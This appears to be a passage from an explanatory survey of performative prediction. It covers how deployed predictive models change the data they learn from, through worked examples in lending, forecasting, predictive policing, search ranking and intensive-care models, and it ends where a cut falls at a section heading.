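When the response is strong but continuous, a stable model exists under the mild conditions of the previous section, but even a cleverer procedure than retraining is unlikely to find it quickly in general. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that once εβ/γ is clearly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution must exist, because a path from a known starting point has to end somewhere, but the path may be exponentially long. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any other in the class, including finding a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone), for which nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases.

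The problem stays hard even when the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly to the parameters. The difficulty comes from having many parameters with limits on their values. Without those limits, the problem would reduce to solving a system of linear equations. With a single parameter and a continuous response, one could find the crossing on Simon's graph by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Anagnostides and colleagues also proved, without relying on any unproven assumption about PPAD, that any procedure that learns about the population only by refitting models needs exponentially many refits in the worst case.

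When the ratio is just above 1, the feasibility of finding an approximately stable model depends on how much error is permitted. The researchers' algorithm finds one quickly, even with many parameters, if the ratio exceeds 1 by no more than an amount proportional to the fourth power of the permitted error. Halving the permitted error therefore divides the permitted excess by 16. An algorithm by Diakonikolas (2025) allows an excess proportional to the error itself, but its running time grows much faster as the error shrinks. Hard cases appear at ratios not much higher than this. For an error of 0.001 on the researchers' scale, they exist at a ratio of about 1.07.

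These results describe the worst case, so a particular lender's problem could be easy even at a ratio of 3. An organisation can also add a penalty that brings the ratio back below 1, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a penalty that strong may eliminate the stable models worth finding.

### Drawing a model at random

Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by having the organisation keep a list of models and draw one at random for each prediction, so no single model has to be stable. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

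A suitable list comes from online learning, in which a learner repeatedly chooses a model, sees a new case and incurs the model's loss on it. The learner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus that of the fixed model that would have done best on the same T cases. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its regret per round shrinks towards zero, even when an adversary picks each case after seeing the model. Such an adversary can imitate any population, including one that reacts with a jump. Farina and Perdomo proved that if an organisation runs a no-regret algorithm on a bounded loss and then draws at random from the models it deployed, the mixture is stable to within the regret per round.

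The proof is short because regret and stability involve almost the same comparison. Both judge an alternative model on data that the deployed models produced, not on data the alternative would have produced. Low regret means that no fixed model would have done much better on the cases that actually turned up, while stability concerns the average over all the cases that might have turned up. Each round's case is a fresh draw from the distribution that the current model produces, so the differences between performance on that case and average performance have a mean of zero, and the regret bound carries over to stability. The argument doesn't depend on the size or smoothness of the population's response.

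In the threshold example, fitting each new model to all the past data instead of only the latest round is enough. The best prediction is then the average of all past outcomes. The outcome is 1 for predictions up to 1/2 and 0 for predictions above it. Starting from a prediction of 0, the rounds go as follows.

| Round | Prediction | Outcome | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
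| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.444 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.571 | 0 | 0.327 |

The outcomes alternate forever, but the predictions approach 1/2. Over 100 rounds, the average loss is 0.275. On the same outcomes, a fixed prediction c would have an average loss of 0.25 + (c − 0.5)², which is never below 0.25. The mixture of these 100 models is therefore within 0.025 of stability, and the gap keeps shrinking with more rounds. Retraining only on the latest data has a loss of 1 in every round.

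An even simpler mixture predicts 0.499 half the time and 0.501 the other half. Outcomes of 1 and 0 are then equally common, and the mixture's average loss is about 0.251, while no single prediction can average below 0.25 on those outcomes.

### What a stable mixture does not give

The guarantee compares the mixture with other models only on the data the mixture produces. Another model may have a much lower loss on the data that its own use would produce. In the threshold example, the mixture happens to be nearly the best available, but Farina and Perdomo point out that a stable solution can have the highest possible loss.

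A mixture also does not give an organisation one model to publish. In the threshold example, averaging 0.499 and 0.501 gives 0.5, but if the school predicted 0.5 for everyone, nobody would get help, everyone would drop out, and the best fit would be 1. Averaging parameters works when the response is weak enough, as in Farina and Perdomo's procedure for reducing the number of deployments. When the response jumps, the school has to keep choosing between the two predictions at random. Two students with identical records can then get predictions of 0.499 and 0.501, and only one of them gets help. Farina and Perdomo see mixtures as practical because students respond to their own prediction, not to the mixture behind it. But a school would have trouble justifying the difference to the parents of the student who got no help, and a pollster who has to print one number cannot use a mixture.

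The theorem also applies to the whole history of models, not to the latest one. Farina and Perdomo suggest it helps explain why common methods such as gradient descent don't produce runaway feedback in practice. That explanation is only partial, because most organisations deploy their newest model, which may keep changing, instead of drawing from old ones. The algorithms Farina and Perdomo use to get low regret also need a convex loss, so these results don't cover neural networks.

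### Several predictors and one population

Several organisations often make predictions about the same people or prices, and each one's model changes the data that the others learn from. Suppose that large grain producers each forecast the price of grain and plant more when they expect a high price. If n producers all forecast a price p, the actual price is 10 − 0.4np. With two producers, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable price by 0.8, so the forecasts settle. With three, the factor is 1.2. Forecasts that start at 4 go to 5.2, 3.76 and 5.49, and swing ever further from the stable price of about 4.55. The forecasts diverge because of the producers' combined influence, since a single producer retraining alone would have a factor of only 0.4 and would settle quickly.

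*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) showed that the result of retraining can be much more erratic than a widening swing. In its model, several agents predict the same outcome from a set of features, and each prediction pushes the outcome the other way in proportion to the agent's influence. The paper compares the agents to hedge funds, whose influence depends on their capital. Each agent's parameters are positive weights that add up to 1. After each round, the agent multiplies every weight by a factor that depends on the slope of the loss, then rescales the weights so that they still add up to 1. A learning rate sets the size of these adjustments.

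If the learning rates are small enough relative to the agents' combined influence, the weights converge to a stable point, which in this model also has the lowest total loss. But for any fixed learning rate, enough combined influence can produce chaos, even with only two features. A single agent with enough influence can also produce it. Piliouras and Yu call the system chaotic when it has an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate. A tiny error in measuring the starting weights then makes the long-run path unpredictable. A market could become chaotic just because more funds enter it while each fund keeps learning at the same rate.

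But total influence is a crude measure because it leaves out who affects whom. In *The Reflexivity Threshold*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) use a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is an upper limit on how far agent i's best model can move when agent j's model moves by one unit. The matrix's spectral radius is the factor by which disturbances grow or shrink per round in the long run if every response is as strong as these limits allow. If it is below 1, retraining converges from any starting point to the only stable set of models. For the three grain producers, every entry is 0.4 and the spectral radius is 1.2.

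The matrix can show that retraining converges when a cruder test cannot. Suppose four lenders stand in a ring and each affects only the next, with a strength of 0.8. An earlier condition by Narang and colleagues uses the square root of the sum of the squared strengths, which is 1.6 here, too high to guarantee convergence. The spectral radius is 0.8, so retraining does converge. A disturbance can still grow before it dies out. Suppose a large bank and a small lender each respond to their own past models with a strength of 0.5, and the bank's model also affects the small lender's with a strength of 10. If only the bank's model is off at first, by 1, the small lender's will be off by 10 in each of the next two rounds and by 7.5 in the one after that.

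Mahrous and Di Pietro also show that no general guarantee can extend to spectral radii above 1. They construct systems with a spectral radius slightly above 1 and two possible hidden states, whose stable points lie far apart. The observations are so noisy that for some time no learner can reliably tell the two states apart, so losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever learning rule the agents use. But the proof covers at most 1/(2(ρ − 1)) rounds, where ρ is the spectral radius. That is 50 rounds at a spectral radius of 1.01 and one round at 1.5. The result therefore covers fewer rounds as feedback gets stronger, and it does not show that every system above 1 is impossible to learn. The spectral radius of a real market would also be hard to measure, because this requires knowing how each firm's best model would change if a rival deployed a different one.

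Random mixtures extend to this setting. Farina and Perdomo show that if every agent uses a no-regret algorithm, the joint history of their models is a stable mixture, however many agents there are and however strong their influence is. This is compatible with the chaos in Piliouras and Yu, who keep the learning rate fixed, because Farina and Perdomo's gradient method shrinks its steps over time. But to use the mixture, all the agents would have to coordinate by drawing the same past round and deploying their models from it, which competing firms have little reason to do.

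### Populations that respond slowly

In all these examples, people respond fully to one model before the next refit. Habits and reputations change more slowly. Farina and Perdomo describe a setting from Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) in which the data distribution moves each round only a fraction α of the way towards the one that the current model would eventually produce.

A slow response reduces the swings in self-defeating predictions. If the hospital whose predictions alternated between 20% and 40% starts with both its model and its readmission rate at 20%, and α is 1/2, the rate moves only halfway to 40%. The next model then predicts 30%, which is stable. With the same α, predictions at the hospital with the stronger effect also converge, because each round multiplies their distance from 30% by −0.25 instead of −1.5. In the threshold example with α = 0.1, the predictions still never settle,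 but they end up alternating between about 47% and 53% instead of between 0 and 100%.

Self-fulfilling predictions don't benefit in the same way. In the loan example, each round of retraining halved the distance to 40%, but with an α of 1/2 it leaves three quarters of the distance. With a feedback strength of 1.5, predictions still grow without limit, but by a factor of 1.25 per round instead of 1.5, which makes the problem harder to notice early.

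Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to data that can depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models. A no-regret algorithm still produces a sequence of models whose average loss is about as low as that of any fixed model on the same data. But this comparison leaves out more when the data depend on a long history. If a music platform had used another model from the start, its listeners might have developed different tastes, and the theorem does not cover how well that model would have predicted them.

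## Why a stable model can still be a bad one

A stable model is the best fit only to the data its own use produces. A performatively optimal model is the one with the lowest risk when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that neither property implies the other. A model can also have both properties and still harm people.

### A coin that the forecast can bias

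Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stability and optimality with a biased coin. Each toss comes with a label x, either +1 or −1. The model assigns heads a probability of 1/2 + θx, where θ is its only parameter, and the coin then lands heads with probability 1/2 + μx + εθx. Here μ is the coin's bias without the forecast's influence, and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the toss.

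Let μ and ε both be 0.2. When the label is +1, the model predicts 0.5 + θ and the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ. The case for the other label is symmetric, so both labels have the same average squared loss.

| θ | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |
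| 0.45 | 95% | 79% | 0.1915 |

The stable parameter is μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, because predicting a 75% chance of heads makes heads come up 75% of the time. The optimal parameter is μ/(1 − 2ε) = 1/3, even though it predicts an 83% chance of heads and heads comes up only 77% of the time.

The inaccurate forecast has a lower average loss because it makes the coin more predictable. If a coin lands heads with probability q, even a perfect forecast has an average squared loss of q(1 − q), which is largest for a fair coin. Raising q from 75% to 76.7% reduces this unavoidable loss by 0.0086, while the forecast's error of almost seven points adds only 0.0044. A forecaster paid for accuracy would therefore gain by misreporting.

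When the forecast is self-defeating, the forecaster gains by understating the chance of heads. With ε = −0.2, the stable prediction is 66.7%, but a prediction of 64.3% has slightly lower risk because it raises the actual chance of heads to 67.1%.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a simple identity to separate two ways of predicting well. Suppose that model φ is in use and an organisation considers replacing it with model θ. The risk of θ after deployment is

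Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term measures learning, or how well θ fits the data that exist now. The term in brackets measures steering, or the change in θ's loss caused by θ's effect on the data.

In the coin example, the optimal model has a risk of 0.1944 on the stable model's data, which is worse than the stable model's 0.1875. But deploying the optimal model changes the data in a way that lowers its risk by 0.0111, to 0.1833.

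Retraining minimises only the first term. If the forecaster started with θ = 1/3, the next two refits would give 0.267 and 0.253, moving back towards 0.25. Each refit improves the fit to the latest data but increases the risk after deployment.

### What lower risk means for borrowers

The same arithmetic applies to loans, where, unlike with coin flips, a change in the outcome can harm people. In the running loan example, a prediction p leads to a default rate of 0.2 + 0.5p. For a second, riskier group, the rate is 0.45 + 0.5p.

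| Default rate at the ordinary interest rate | Model | Prediction | Actual default rate | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Stable | 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| 20% | Optimal | 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 45% | Stable | 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 45% | Optimal | 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

The bank minimises its risk on the safer group by predicting that nobody will default. It then charges them the ordinary interest rate, and half as many default as under the stable model. It minimises its risk on the riskier group by predicting that all of them will default and charging so much interest that 95% do. A prediction of 0% would be best for these borrowers, since only 45% would default, but it would give the bank a risk of 0.45, the highest of any prediction.

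In this example, the optimum flips from 0% to 100% when the default rate at the ordinary interest rate passes 25%. Squared loss rewards the bank for moving outcomes towards whichever extreme is easier to reach, regardless of whether borrowers repay or default.

### Several stable models

The coin and both groups of borrowers each have one stable prediction. Stronger feedback can create several, as in a bank run. Suppose a new batch of deposits matures at a bank every month. A public model forecasts the share p of the batch that savers will withdraw instead of renewing, and the share they actually withdraw is 3p² − 2p³. This invented curve is S-shaped, so savers barely react to a small forecast, react strongly once it nears half, and almost all withdraw when it nears 100%.

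The curve crosses the diagonal of Simon's graph at 0%, 50% and 100%, so any one of these forecasts would come true if it were made. If the model is refitted each month to the previous month's withdrawals, the result depends on the first forecast.

| Month | Forecast, starting from 45% | Forecast, starting from 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55% |
| 2 | 42.5% | 57.5% |
| 3 | 38.9% | 61.1% |
| 4 | 33.6% | 66.4% |
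| 5 | 26.3% | 73.7% |
| 6 | 17.1% | 82.9% |
| 7 | 7.7% | 92.3% |
| 8 | 1.7% | 98.3% |

The curve has a slope of 1.5 at the middle crossing, so a small error there grows by half every month, and retraining reaches 50% only if it starts there. Near 0% and 100% the curve is almost flat, so errors shrink towards zero.

A bank whose forecast is stuck at 100% has records in which every predicted run happened. Nothing in them shows that a forecast of 40% would have led to calm. A cautious experiment, such as forecasting 90% for a month, wouldn't show this either, because savers would withdraw 97.2% and the lower forecast would look like a mistake. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

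We can't use accuracy to choose between the forecasts of 0% and 100%, because both have zero error. Both are also stable and performatively optimal, even though one of them empties the bank.

Anyone with data from the current model can test whether it is stable by refitting it and checking whether the result changes. Optimality is harder to certify because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, it depends on how every other model would perform on the data that model would produce, and most of those data do not exist.

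### How far apart stable and optimal models can be

The distinction between stable and optimal models matters less if the response is weak. Perdomo and colleagues proved that with a strongly convex loss, every stable model is within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. As in the convergence theorem, ε is the sensitivity and γ the minimum curvature of the loss. L is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data.

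The argument again weighs learning against steering. Suppose the optimal model lies at distance d from the stable one. On the stable model's data, curvature makes the optimal model's loss higher by at least γd²/2. The optimal model's effect on the data must make up for this, since its overall loss is no higher than the stable model's. But switching from the stable model to the optimal one shifts the data by at most εd, which changes the loss by at most Lεd. So γd²/2 is at most Lεd, and d is at most 2Lε/γ.

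In the loan example, L is 1, ε is 0.5 and γ is 2, so the limit is 0.5. The true distance for the safer group is 0.4. A guarantee to within 50 percentage points would be little use to a bank. If each point of predicted default added only a twentieth of a point of actual default, the limit would be 0.05. The stable prediction would then be 21.1% and the optimal one 19.4%.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that, with stronger responses, retraining can converge to the worst model available. For example, a trading fund chooses a position θ between −1 and 1, and its own trading moves the price by 0.75θ. The fund earns the position times the price move and pays θ²/2 in costs.

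With a position of 1, the price moves by 0.75 and the fund makes 0.25. Given that price move, a position of 0.75 would have made 0.28, so refitting the model sets the position to 0.75. The price then moves by only 0.56, and the profit drops to 0.14. Each refit appears to improve profit when judged on the latest data, but lowers the actual profit. The position shrinks towards zero, where the fund makes no profit, the worst result of any position.

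The convergence theorem applies here because the ratio εβ/γ is 0.75. Miller and colleagues show that the same thing happens in their example whenever the ratio is between 1/2 and 1. The distance theorem also holds, but it only guarantees that the best position is within 1.5 of the stable one, and every allowed position is within 1 of zero.

Predictions can affect how much outcomes vary as well as their average. In another example from the same paper, the average outcome is the same whatever the model predicts, but the standard deviation grows with the prediction. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation equals the prediction, the stable prediction is 10, with an average squared error of 100. A prediction of 5 is too low by 5 on average, but it reduces the standard deviation to 5, so the average squared error is only 25 + 25 = 50. The stable prediction is 10 however strongly predictions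 affect the spread.

When every prediction is self-fulfilling, as can happen with the equally good songs, every model is stable, so requiring stability rules none of them out. Miller and colleagues describe such a case, where larger predictions make the outcomes more spread out, so predicting zero gives the lowest risk.

### Searching for an optimal model

To find an optimal model, an organisation needs to know how people would respond to models it is not using. One approach is to deploy slightly altered versions of the current model and move towards whichever has the lower risk after deployment, known as the performative risk. Unless this risk is convex, shaped like a single bowl, the search can stop at a model that is better than similar models but not the best overall. Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk is convex if εβ/γ is at most 1/2, half the limit for retraining,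 and the response meets a further condition. Any fixed model's loss on the data produced by a model halfway between two others must be no higher than its loss on an even mixture of the data those two produce. For some kinds of response, including simple shifts of the outcome under squared loss, the performative risk is convex however strong the feedback is.

Deploying slightly varied models yields little information per deployment, so Miller and colleagues propose first estimating how the data respond to the model. When the data shift in proportion to the model's parameters, the organisation can deploy a series of randomly chosen models and use regression to estimate the shift. It then gathers data with all parameters set to zero, adds the estimated shift for each candidate model, and picks the candidate with the lowest simulated risk. With ten times as many parameters, this method needs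 about ten times as many samples, while the method of small variations needs about a hundred times as many. In a simulation of loan applicants with weak feedback, the regression method converged after a few thousand samples, while the method of small variations had not fully converged after a million.

A few deployments are enough only if the shape of the response is known. In the loan example, the default rate rises in a straight line with the prediction, so two deployments are enough. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 0% and 10% would lead to withdrawals of 0% and 2.8%. A straight line through those points implies withdrawals of 28% at a forecast of 100%, when savers would in fact withdraw everything. More data at the same two forecasts would not correct this error. Random deployment also means giving real applicants scores that nobody believes, which a lender would struggle to defend.

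A third approach treats the search as a bandit problem, named after the choice of which slot machine to play next. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an algorithm by Jagadeesan and colleagues (2022) that uses the data from each deployment to estimate the risk of models it has not tried. Each estimate may be off by up to Lε times the distance between the deployed model and the untested one. If the estimate minus this margin is still higher than the lowest risk seen so far, the algorithm discards the untested model.

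In the loan example, suppose the bank has deployed only the prediction of 40%, which has a risk of 0.24. On the same data, a prediction of 100% has a risk of 0.60. Its true risk can differ from this by at most 0.30, so it is at least 0.30, and the bank can rule out that prediction without charging anyone the corresponding interest rate. But the method requires ε, or a safe upper limit on it, and is slow when there are many parameters. With ten parameters, the general guarantee may require about 4,000 times as many rounds to halve the average shortfall from the optimum.

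### The objection that this is optimised steering

All three methods look for the model that predicts best after people have reacted to it. If accuracy is the goal, the methods favour changing people's behaviour whenever that is easier than understanding it. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) gives the example of a video platform that rewards creators for consistency because the audience of a consistent channel is easier to predict. The platform could also recommend addictive videos to increase viewing.

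Retraining treats the current data as given, so it doesn't deliberately steer people. But it still changes them, and nobody compares the possible results. In the loan example, the stable model doubles the default rate of the safer group, and the optimal model would undo that damage. Sometimes changing people is also the purpose, as when a school predicts who will drop out because it wants to change what happens. The objection to steering is therefore strongest when prediction error is used to decide which changes to make.

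An organisation could instead choose the model with the best outcomes, such as the fewest defaults, and estimate people's responses with the same methods. Miller and colleagues say that in social settings the loss has to balance accuracy against the harm a model does by influencing people. The difficulty is then agreeing on what counts as harm and measuring it, which may be easier for a bank with good records of defaults than for a video platform.

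### Performative power

A firm can gain from steering only if it can move people. Hardt and colleagues measure this ability as performative power. The definition starts with a set of people U, a set F of actions that the firm could take, and a measure of distance between outcomes. If z(u) is person u's current outcome and z_f(u) is what the outcome would be after action f, then

P = the largest value, over all f in F, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u).

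In the loan example, the actions are the predictions from 0% to 100% and the outcome is default. The bank can lower the default rate from its stable value of 40% to 20% or raise it to 70%, so its performative power is 0.3, the larger of the two changes.

Hardt and colleagues prove that ordinary training on existing data comes within 4LP of the lowest possible performative risk. A firm with almost no power therefore has almost nothing to gain from steering. But a firm with a lot of power may still have little to gain, because the limit can be far above the true gain. For the loan bank, the limit is 1.2, while the true gain for the safer group is 0.04.

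Power also depends on competition. Hardt and colleagues consider a market in which many firms predict the same thing and each participant picks a firm at random. As the number of firms grows, each has less influence over the data, and the market approaches a stable model. If the firms collude, they can act as a monopoly and choose the performatively optimal model instead. Competition limits steering, but it doesn't always protect people. In the loan example, competing lenders would leave the safer group with a default rate of 40%, while a cartel that cared only about accuracy would reduce it to 20%. The riskier group would do slightly better under competition.

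### Measuring the power of a search engine

In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service in search results. Google had moved rival services down the list and placed its own in a prominent box. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) used the case to test whether outsiders could measure performative power without access to Google's systems.

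They wrote a browser extension that rearranges search pages on the user's own computer. For each search, it hides the page for about 40 milliseconds while it applies an arrangement chosen at random. It might leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, hide the advertisements and shopping boxes, or combine hiding with a swap. Someone who repeats a search sees the same arrangement. The extension records the position of each click but not the search terms.

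From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks. The researchers discarded clicks from each person's first four days, in case people behaved differently at first, and clicks on pages that the extension could not read reliably. This left 45,625 clicks, 98.9% of them on Google.

Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when it appeared second. When it appeared third, it lost 27 percentage points, well over half its clicks. Performative power is the largest effect Google could have through any action available to it, so each of these drops is a lower limit on its power over clicks on that result.

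Adding advertisements and a shopping box while moving the top result down one place cut its clicks by 66%. With the box alone, the loss was 53%. These estimates are less certain than the others because only 3.2% of the recorded events, about 1,460 clicks, involved pages with a shopping box, and those were spread over several arrangements.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner repeat a rough calculation of how this could affect a rival shopping site. They assume that 80% of the site's search referrals come from Google and that the site ranks in the top two results for 70% of those. They also assume that the loss in second place is a fifth smaller than the 66% measured in first place, and they use the smaller loss for both places. Google could then influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the traffic. They call this a conservative lower limit, but it depends on assumed shares and on the least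 certain of the measured effects.

The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted by email, so they may not be typical of Google's users. The effect of position probably holds more widely, since the Commission had reported a similar loss in the United Kingdom for a drop of two places. But the experiment measured clicks, so it cannot show whether people found what they were looking for.

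Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also found that whichever result appeared first received the most clicks, even when the extension had put it there. Ranking results by clicks would therefore have changed little in any of the arrangements they tried, so all of them were close to stable. Only comparing the arrangements suggested that Google's original order was better, because its top result drew more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when moved there.

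## When the model decides which outcomes are recorded

A prediction can distort the next model's training data even if nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose a police force sends most of its patrols to the districts where a model predicts most crime. Officers record the crimes they come across, which are only in the places they patrol. When the force fits the next model to these records, the heavily patrolled districts appear to have even more crime, although the true crime rates have not changed.

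In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) distinguish incidents that officers discover on patrol from incidents that residents report. Only discovered incidents depend directly on where the model sends officers, so they first consider a city that records only those.

### Two districts and an urn

In their model, one officer visits either district A or district B each day. An urn contains one ball for every recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and visits the matching district. She finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Whenever she finds one, she adds another ball of that district's colour, which makes future visits there more likely.

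Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime, so B should get 11/21 of them, or 52.4%. If the urn starts with equal numbers of red and black balls, B produces 52.4% of the new records, and its share of the patrols begins to rise. When that share reaches 52.4%, the officer visits B more often and also finds more crime per visit, so B's share of new records rises to 54.8%.

| B's share of patrols | B's expected share of new records |
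|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 52.4% | 54.8% |
| 70% | 72.0% |
| 90% | 90.8% |
| 100% | 100% |

B's share of new records stays above its share of patrols until both reach 100%. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the officer goes to B with probability 1, even though A has almost as much crime.

If the two districts have the same crime rate, each one's expected share of new records equals its share of patrols, so the patrols don't tend towards an even split. The final split depends on the starting records and on chance. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely.

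The drift to one district can be very slow. With crime rates of 10% and 11% and 100 balls of each colour at the start, B's share would typically be only about 56% after 20,000 daily patrols, which would take more than 50 years. A larger difference in crime rates speeds up the drift. Discarding old records also speeds it up, because new discoveries then make up more of the total.

Both conditions held when the researchers simulated Oakland, California. They compared the two districts with the most recorded incidents and started the urn with 609 and 379 balls to match those records. They used estimates of drug use to set the true rates at 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. In simulations of 1,000 days, the urn eventually sent all patrols to the first district, whose correct share of patrols was 56.7%.

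Reports from residents weaken the loop because they come from both districts wherever the officer is. If reports and discoveries count equally and both reflect the true crime rates, the researchers' equation puts the first Oakland district's share at about 60%, so the error is much smaller. This result assumes that residents are equally likely to report crime everywhere, but Ensign and colleagues point to considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

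### Discounting the expected discoveries

Their correction gives less weight to a discovery in a district where a patrol was likely anyway. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds the new record only if its colour differs from the first ball's. If 90% of the balls are black, she discards 90% of her discoveries in B and 10% of those in A. She visits B nine times as often as A but keeps discoveries there at a ninth of the rate, so the two effects cancel. B then produces 52.4% of the new records whatever its current share of patrols, and its share of patrols settles at that level. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they weight each response in inverse proportion to the person's chance of being sampled.

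Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol, a commercial program that Los Angeles and other American cities have used. PredPol models crimes like earthquakes and their aftershocks, so each crime raises the predicted chance of others nearby. In 300 one-year simulations, PredPol's patrol shares fluctuated wildly and did not settle at the right level. When the researchers filtered the discoveries before giving them to the program, the shares still fluctuated, but around the correct value.

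The correction is wasteful when patrols are very uneven. With a 90–10 split and equal crime rates, the officer throws away 82% of her discoveries. The correction also cannot help with a district that gets no patrols, because there are no discoveries there to reweight. And it adjusts only for the number of visits, so if officers in one district record minor offences that officers elsewhere ignore, the corrected records will still exaggerate the first district's crime.

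Kristian Lum and William Isaac had already simulated PredPol's method in Oakland in 2016, using the city's past records and a synthetic population of drug users. They found that it would keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods. Both studies used simulations and did not follow real patrols, so they show that the loop can arise but not how far it has skewed policing in any city. Measuring that would require a record of where the software sent officers and an estimate of crime that does not depend on patrols, such as a survey of victims.

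### Applicants who never get a loan

Lenders have the same problem, because a lender learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. Suppose a bank rejects anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 20%. Its model predicts 30% for people with short credit histories, but 12% of them would default. The bank lends them nothing, so it has no new repayment records with which to correct the prediction when it refits the model.

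The opposite mistake corrects itself. If the model predicts 12% for another group whose true rate is 30%, the bank lends to them, sees the defaults and raises its prediction. The bank now predicts 30% for both groups, but it is right about only one of them. This model is stable on the data it produces, and its predictions for approved borrowers can be accurate, but the bank's measure of error leaves out the people it wrongly rejects.

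In the urn model, a day without a patrol adds nothing to a district's crime count, so the district looks safer than it is. But when a bank rejects a loan applicant, the repayment record is blank instead of a false zero. This makes the missing data easier to notice, but no easier to fill in. Reweighting works if the bank approved some applicants like the rejected ones and knows how likely it was to approve them. If it approved none, it has to lend to a few to find out whether they would repay, and accept the possible losses.

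Ensign and colleagues note that employers see job performance only for the people they hire, and that courts can observe reoffending only among released prisoners. If an applicant is wrongly rejected or a prisoner is wrongly denied release, no one sees the evidence that would correct the mistake.

### Patients who never get a treatment

Hospitals usually know what happened to their patients, but not what would have happened under another treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. Its model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO and more of them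 die. The retrained model then predicts 0%. If ECMO improves enough to save many such patients, the hospital will not be able to learn this from its own records.

False alarms can come true in a similar way. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, point out that if a model wrongly classifies a patient as terminally ill, and she dies because doctors stop treating her, retraining on her death makes the same mistake more likely. A silent trial, in which the hospital runs the model without showing doctors its predictions, cannot detect this problem because the predictions do not affect anyone's care.

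Adam and colleagues simulated the process with about 31,000 intensive-care records. They trained models to predict death within 48 hours, then updated them each year. In the worst case they studied, every false alarm was recorded as a death. The alarm cutoff that maximised a common measure of initial performance flagged 19% of the patients who would have survived. A more cautious cutoff flagged 9%, and the models using it performed better on average after 2002.

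In a hospital with 1,000 patients, 100 of whom would die anyway, a false-alarm rate of 19% would add 171 deaths to the records under the worst-case assumption, more than the original 100. A rate of 9% would add 81.

Real doctors would overrule some of these alarms. Adam and colleagues tested a model with a 20% false-alarm rate, with half of its false alarms corrected at random. It deteriorated less than a model with a 10% rate whose false alarms were all recorded as deaths, even though both started with about the same number of false records. They explain that a stricter cutoff removes only the borderline false alarms, while random correction removes some at every level of predicted risk.

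### Models that succeed and look worse

Effective treatment distorts the records in the other direction. The readmission model's warnings, for example, look wrong when follow-up care prevents the readmissions it predicted. Balcarcel and colleagues note that models that lead to the most effective treatment may therefore appear the least accurate.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured this effect in simulations where the model's true accuracy never changed. When the alerts raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, the model's apparent sensitivity (the share of cases it catches) was off by about 40% of its true value, and its apparent precision (the share of alerts that are correct) by about 65%.

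The correction estimates how many cases the alerts prevented and adds them back. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate without extra care. The alerts lead doctors to treat 40 more of them, and treatment lowers each patient's risk by 50 percentage points, which prevents about 20 cases. The records show only 30 cases among the flagged patients, so the model's precision appears to be 30%. Adding back the 20 prevented cases gives the correct figure of 50%.

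In the simulations, the corrected estimates closely tracked the true ones. A real hospital would first have to find out how well the treatment works, and ordinary records can mislead because doctors often treat the sickest patients most. The method also assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts and makes one prediction per patient. Withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients would avoid some of these assumptions, but those patients might receive worse care.

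A drop in measured accuracy is therefore ambiguous. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) shows that a model may become worse at distinguishing high-risk from low-risk patients after deployment because its use has helped them. It also shows that a model can remain accurate while its use harms patients, as in the ECMO example.

### What happens when hospitals retrain

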